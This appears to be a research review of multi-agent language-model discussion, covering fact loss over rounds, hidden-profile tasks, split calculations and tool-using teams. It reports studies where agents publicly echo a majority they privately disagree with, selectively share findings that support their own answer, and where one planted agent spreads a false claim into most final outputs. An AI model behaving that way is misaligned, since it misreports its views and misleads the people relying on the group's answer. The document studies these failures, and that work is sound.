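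The same model can therefore lengthen a short answer and shorten a long one. This may be why discussion lengthened the ideas in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, which started at a few words each, while the fact-filled opening posts in the study by Wan and colleagues lost so much. The comparison is limited because a text can keep its length and still lose its facts, as in the passport example, and Perez and colleagues did not count facts. So the longer programs from MacNet and the longer summaries on which Becker's agents agreed slightly more often are not evidence that the original information survived.

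The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. A discussion prompt that asks for an updated view falls between the two, because it lets the agent decide what to include. In a test with Llama3-8B, a higher sampling temperature also strengthened the pull when the model rephrased or took inspiration from a text. Wan and colleagues ran their discussions at a fairly high temperature of 1.2, so agents might lose less detail at an ordinary setting.

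### Fewer facts and fewer disagreements

The agents in the study by Wan and colleagues came to agree as they lost facts. The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the agents' yes-or-no answers, which is 0.69 when a group is evenly split, 0.38 when one agent in eight disagrees, and 0 when all agree. For GPT-4.1, this entropy fell steadily over the rounds in every type of network. The researchers call the loss of facts alongside growing agreement a deliberative illusion, because the agreement looks like progress while the agents have less and less evidence.

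Agents can lose facts without losing their disagreements. An agent can evidently defend the same answer for three rounds and still lose most of the reasons for it. When a prompt told agents to keep their original views unless the evidence against them was overwhelming, they disagreed far more but kept hardly any more facts. Telling them to be open-minded also made little difference to how many facts they kept.

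Wan and colleagues also suggest that groups drift towards the answer the model already tends to give. They asked each model for its own answer and found that it matched the majority answer after discussion in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and network. But they gave the model the full background first, so the answers could also match because both reflect the evidence. Asking the question without the background would better measure the model's prior tendency.

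#### Does the loss mislead anyone?

A group can drop half of its facts and still give a fair account if it keeps the right ones. Wan and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a reader a significantly wrong idea of the issue. GPT-5 judged that the facts still mentioned by at least one GPT-4.1 agent would do so for 31.0% of the dilemmas after round one and 64.5% after round three. For news, the figure rose from 33.9% to 58.4%.

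In at least about 90% of cases, the facts that every agent mentioned would mislead, but this was already true after the first round and hardly changed afterwards. The agents had started with different, deliberately incomplete sets of facts, so they would have had few in common anyway.

The number of facts a group kept was only weakly correlated with whether the remaining facts were misleading (−0.26 for dilemmas and −0.31 for news), so which facts disappear must matter too. The story in the passport case is much the same without the price of the trip, but without the earlier reminders, the woman appears to be springing a trap on her boyfriend.

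Evidence that fact loss leads to wrong decisions is weaker. Wan and colleagues took dilemmas on which nearly all people agreed and which the model judged correctly when it had the full background. After discussion, the majority of agents chose wrongly in 19.2% of them. Because the model had judged all of these cases correctly alone, discussion could not improve its score. The agents also began with partial information and an assigned answer, which was wrong for some of them. Any of these factors could have produced the errors, even without fact loss.

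In a further test on news, one agent received a false claim in place of real facts and argued for the opposite answer to the rest. The claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every such claim as false when it could read the whole article. Only 19.3% of critical facts survived these discussions, compared with 32.2% in ordinary discussions of news. Wan and colleagues instead use a baseline of 46.5%, which is their figure for dilemmas. The hostile agent therefore seems to have reduced the survival rate by about 13 percentage points, not the 27 their comparison implies. The test did not vary how many true facts the agents kept, so it cannot establish that losing facts let the false claim spread.

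### When a shorter answer is good enough

For a question like 6 + 4 × 5 − 3, "23" is a complete answer, so the agents lose nothing if they stop repeating their working once they have checked it. Shortening an answer is also harmless when it removes repetition, or when the reader has the original material and wants only a verdict.

Longer replies are not generally more reliable either. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each answer questions about pictures in conversation with a simulated user. The longest fifth of each model's replies was the least accurate. For one model, the gap in accuracy between the shortest and longest replies reached 19.3 points. Hard questions may draw longer replies, so shortening a reply would not necessarily make it more accurate.

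Omitting a fact does damage when someone relies on the shortened text and the fact would have changed their conclusion. This is a particular danger in a discussion, because the next agent may have no other source. It is also hard to tell in advance which facts are safe to omit. In the picture experiments, two annotators picked the smallest set of objects from which a person could answer each question. Eleven open models averaged 60.4% with the whole picture and 45.5% with only those objects. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model tested, lost only three points. The effect may be smaller in text, because objects cut out of a scene lose their surroundings in a way that facts in a list do not.

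### Ways to keep the detail

Wan and colleagues tested several simple changes. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that survived three rounds on news, where they reported that figure. In ordinary discussion among copies of GPT-4.1, 32.2% survived.

| Change | Critical facts kept |
|---|---|
| Tell agents to keep their facts and details | 32.2 (already part of the standard prompt) |
| Make agents stubborn or open-minded | little change |
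| Mix GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 | 35.7 |
| Mix GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 | 59.8 |
| Use only Gemini 3 | 64.8 |
| Use only Qwen 3.5 | 71.5 |
| Stop GPT-4.1 after one round | 65.9 |

The mix of models from different companies kept more detail than the mix of GPT models, but it did only slightly better than the 56.2% its three members averaged on their own, and worse than two of them. Choosing a model that retains more detail was more effective than mixing, and so was stopping early.

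Wan and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a shared list of evidence, a record of caveats, a memory for individual facts, and a check for missing information before the group agrees. A shared list would keep facts available to every agent, but the agent writing the final answer could still ignore it, and a false claim could enter the list as easily as a true one. A test would have to count the facts in both the list and the final answer.

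Showing agents the original facts again would be simpler. Sai Teja and colleagues tried something similar in conversations with single models. The table shows the eleven open models' average accuracy in percent.

| How the information arrives | Question in pieces | Picture in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 46.0 | 31.6 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 53.0 | 41.5 |
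| One piece per turn, then the whole at the end | 66.8 | 65.9 |

The same models scored 60.4% when they had the complete question and picture from the start. Restoring the complete question and picture at the end therefore more than recovered the accuracy lost by splitting them, and worked better than repeating the pieces along the way.

The models in those conversations were answering short questions about pictures, not pooling evidence, so the size of the gain may differ in a discussion. But the remedy would be easy to try. The script could add a list of 16 short facts to the prompt before the last round, and the list would take up little space compared with several agents' posts.

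Another option is to have one agent write the final answer directly from the opening posts. In GPT-4.1's discussions, these posts together contained every critical fact. Comparing that answer with one written after three rounds would show whether the discussion added enough to make up for the facts it lost.

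## Tests in which each agent holds different information

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the same question and the same background, so agents could offer each other reasoning but no new evidence. Wan and colleagues split the facts among their agents, but mainly to measure how many of the facts survived the discussion. The case for discussion is strongest when agents have to combine separate facts to find the right answer, because a vote collects only their conclusions.

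In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates therefore gives the agents no new information, but they can tell whether the connectors match if they exchange the types themselves. In a version that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying facts got all 60 right.

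Agents can share just their probabilities when each fact is evidence by itself. Three agents each read a different sensor on the same machine, and the sensors' errors were independent. A formula that combined the agents' probabilities gave exactly the result that all the readings together supported. A connector type, by contrast, is not useful evidence until someone compares it with the type of the other connector.

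### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and facts divided among the members favour the right one. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) illustrate this with three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Choice |
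|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A |

Everyone votes for B, and asking each person again would not help. But if each person shares the two facts that only they know, everyone can see that A is better.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to fail at this because people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose that each of the three people mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, while a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the group hears 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, even though A has nearly twice as many in its favour.

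In their experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each student had only part of it, 18% of 38 groups did, even though the researchers had warned them that others might know things they did not. Discussion did not correct the initial bias. In the two versions with split information, the share of students who supported the best candidate fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after, and from 21% to 17%. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that a 2012 meta-analysis of such studies also found that groups spend much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, and choose correctly less often when the information is split.

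### Language models with split facts

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four agents choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

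- the river is just below the bridge to West City;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out West City, and the last two rule out East Town. North Hill also has a driveway, so it is the right choice.

On this and two similar tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start. People scored 12.5%, 38.5% and 60.4% in the same three conditions. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, agents averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion.

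Discussion can therefore find correct answers that a vote misses, but the size of its advantage depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them. The researchers kept a task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents were right at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and at least 80% of the time when each agent had all the facts. This selection ensures that a vote does badly, and the tests do not show how often real decisions have this structure.

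To find out where discussion failed, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| How agents communicate | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a decision | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| The script adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

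The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they did not share them with each other. In the third arrangement, each agent shares one or two relevant facts per round and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarises the strongest evidence before voting. The prompt doesn't include the information that the agents have different facts. Another prompt, which told agents to share everything they knew, raised GPT-4.1's score on the first three tasks only to 46.7%, so a set procedure seems to work better than a general request.

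Adding more discussion helped less reliably. On those three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, though the margins of error are too wide to establish a peak. The gain from discussion also shrank from 34.8 percentage points with three agents to 0.6 with seven. Adding agents here differs from adding agents who all see the same question, because each new agent can bring another fact the group needs. The larger groups also worked on different tasks, with only five for each size.

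Telling one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Babu and colleagues instead use a controller that decides after each message what the group needs next. It may ask the agent that has spoken least for new evidence, or the one that disagrees most with the group for a challenge. They report that this was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion in tests of 12 models. For its safety check, the controller must try every possible next step and discard all but one, so much of the computation does not appear in the short final transcript.

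### Agents that hide disagreement

An agent can withhold its opinion as well as its facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, studied this with a hiring panel of five agents and two candidates. Each finding gives one candidate a point, and the candidate with more points is the better one. All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also have two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so the findings they see favour the weaker candidate four to three. In some groups, up to three agents have four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so each of them can identify the better candidate alone.

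After answering independently, the agents have three rounds of discussion. In each round:

1. An agent reads the others' latest public answers and all the findings that anyone has shared.
2. It gives a public answer and may share one of its private findings.
3. The script separately asks for its private answer, which no other agent will see.

A single round of sharing can correct the mistake or make it worse. Suppose an agent has four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger one. The count becomes seven to four for the stronger candidate if each of the other four agents shares a finding for that candidate, but eight to three for the weaker candidate if each shares its one finding for the weaker candidate instead.

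#### When a right minority can grow

Mansuri and colleagues describe the discussion with three rates:

- c is how often an agent whose private answer conflicts with the visible majority publicly gives the majority's answer;
- a is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately;
- γ is the rate at which agents that see disagreement move to the right answer, minus the rate at which they move away from it.

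If nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the small share of agents that are privately right by

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority grows only if c is below γ ÷ (γ + a). For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.545. With these values, the minority grows by 27% per round if agents hide 30% of their disagreements (c = 0.3) and shrinks by 28% if they hide 80% (c = 0.8).

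The researchers estimated these rates for nine models when the models were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, told to value agreement, or given neither instruction. They defined the gain from discussion as the accuracy of the final majority answer minus the accuracy of a vote before discussion. This gain generally fell as hidden disagreement rose above a team's threshold on the hiring task and HiddenBench. The same pattern appeared in a test of medical diagnosis, but not clearly in MuSiQue, where agents had to combine facts from several documents. Asking for honest answers reduced hidden disagreement and increased the gain.

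#### How much hiding disagreement costs

In another experiment with four models, the script replaced each agent's public answer with the majority answer the agent had just seen. This removed nearly all of the gain from discussion. But the result is almost automatic, because the team's score depends on those same public answers. A wrong majority can hardly ever change if every agent has to repeat it, even if all the agents privately find the right answer.

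In the opposite test, the script published every agent's private answer, and only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so they had little hidden disagreement to reveal. Hiding disagreement can therefore reduce the gain from discussion, but it doesn't explain why those three models gained little.

The measure of withheld dissent also counts agents that read new findings and sincerely change their minds to agree with the majority. The mathematical model does not represent the findings themselves, which may be why it underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when private findings reached the rest of the group.

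What agents chose to share seems to matter at least as much. Reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own answer, while GPT-4o-mini more often shared enough evidence to identify the right candidate. GPT-4o-mini was worse at using that evidence but gained more from discussion. The researchers also ran six models with reasoning on and then with it off or reduced, and all six gained less from discussion with reasoning on.

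### Splitting up a calculation

In a hidden profile, agents may not realise that they need one another's facts. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests tasks in which this need is obvious. Each agent receives an equal share of a set of data and has to submit the answer for the whole set. The 30 tasks are divided into three levels. At the first level, one agent can collect a result from each of the others, for instance to find the largest number. At the second, agents mainly need results from their neighbours, as in a running total. At the third, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting a long list.

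The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell lists three percentages: the success rate of one agent with all the data, the team's success rate, and the share of the single agent's success rate that the team lost.

| Agents in the team | Level one | Level two | Level three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 / 82.0 / 15 | 90.0 / 62.0 / 31 | 80.0 / 41.0 / 49 |
| 10 | 76.7 / 51.3 / 33 | 73.3 / 22.0 / 70 | 60.0 / 9.0 / 85 |
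| 50 | 33.3 / 18.0 / 46 | 30.0 / 6.0 / 80 | 26.7 / 0.0 / 100 |
| 100 | 20.0 / 10.0 / 50 | 13.3 / 5.0 / 62 | 10.0 / 0.0 / 100 |

Teams of two already lose 15% to 49% compared with the single agent, and teams of 50 lose 80% to 100% on the two harder levels. The amount of data grows with the team, so the single agent's task gets harder too. That is why the loss on level two falls from 80% to 62% when the team grows from 50 to 100 agents, even though the team does slightly worse.

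The exact losses are uncertain. The three team scores for two agents average 61.7%, but another summary in the paper gives the same model an average of 34.4% with two agents. The loss would be about 61% if calculated from the lower figure. Both sets of scores fall steeply as teams grow.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of execution logs only partly supports their claim that agents exchange enough information but fail to combine it. In 28.6% of the runs, agents had received all the data and still calculated wrongly, in one case giving 619 instead of 620. But in 37.2%, at least one agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others. In 29.9% of runs, the agents submitted conflicting answers. A single run could have all three problems.

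### Why a fully informed agent is a ceiling

Comparing a team with one agent that has all the data measures how much performance is lost by splitting the information. It does not test whether discussion is a good choice once the information is split. The fully informed agent starts with more facts than any team member has, and such an agent may be impossible to create if the data are private or too long for one model to read. Li and colleagues use their fully informed agents as an upper limit on team performance.

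The limit isn't strict, because an agent may overlook or misuse some of its information. Babu and colleagues report that their controlled discussions sometimes did better than a version in which every agent saw all the information.

Voting among partly informed agents is an alternative to discussion, but a weak one in tasks designed to make voting fail. If agents may share their facts, a stronger alternative is a script that collects all the facts and sends them to one agent. Chu and Shen's script did this in the 60 connector cases, without any conversation, and the agent got every answer right. Such a script can also avoid the loss of facts that occurs when agents repeatedly rewrite one another's messages.

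Asking questions becomes more useful when an agent has more information than it can send. In another test by Chu and Shen, one agent had a table of service decisions, and another knew which entry they needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, a model answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. When the second agent first said which entry it needed, the model answered all 100 correctly. Writing the table more compactly removed this advantage for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries, the compact table fitted within 256 tokens, but the model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It found all 25 when the researchers gave it more room to reason.

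### Agents that gather information with tools

Agents can also gather different information during a task, for instance by searching different websites. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that require tools. The single agent and each team had the same total reasoning budget.

- *Independent* agents work separately, and a script joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
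- *Centralised* teams have a coordinator that assigns work, checks the results and combines them.
- *Decentralised* teams discuss their findings directly over several rounds.
- *Hybrid* teams have a coordinator and some direct discussion.

The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's relative change from it, both in percent.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
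|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57 | +80.8 | +74.5 |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35 | +0.2 | +9.2 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11 | −1.2 | +5.6 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −14.9 | −3.1 | −5.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0 | −50.3 | −41.5 |

Success here rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could examine regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. The Minecraft tasks did not divide naturally in this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, although both were instantly available to every agent. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

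#### How much a check helps

A coordinator can catch an agent's mistake before it reaches the final answer. The paper reports that centralised teams left out necessary earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 16.8%. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams.

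Those last figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens that agents used, so 17.2 doesn't mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, single agents on 53.4% and centralised teams on 53.7%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, while checking brought centralised teams back to roughly the single agent's level. Error amplification by itself had no statistically significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

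Checking also uses part of a fixed budget. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent, while independent agents did 1.7% better.

#### Predicting when a team will help

The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict success from the strength of the language model, the task and measures of how the agents coordinated. It explained 37.3% of the variation in results not used to fit it, or 41.3% with a different measure of language model strength. A version using only language model strength, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the coordination measures added very little.

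The predictions were more accurate for the ranking of the five arrangements than for their scores. They identified the best arrangement in 87% of the held-back cases, although these came from the same six sets of tasks. The study's best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with a suggested threshold of about 45% success. This fits the large gain in financial analysis and the losses in software repair, but decentralised teams still improved on a single agent that completed 62.9% of the office tasks.
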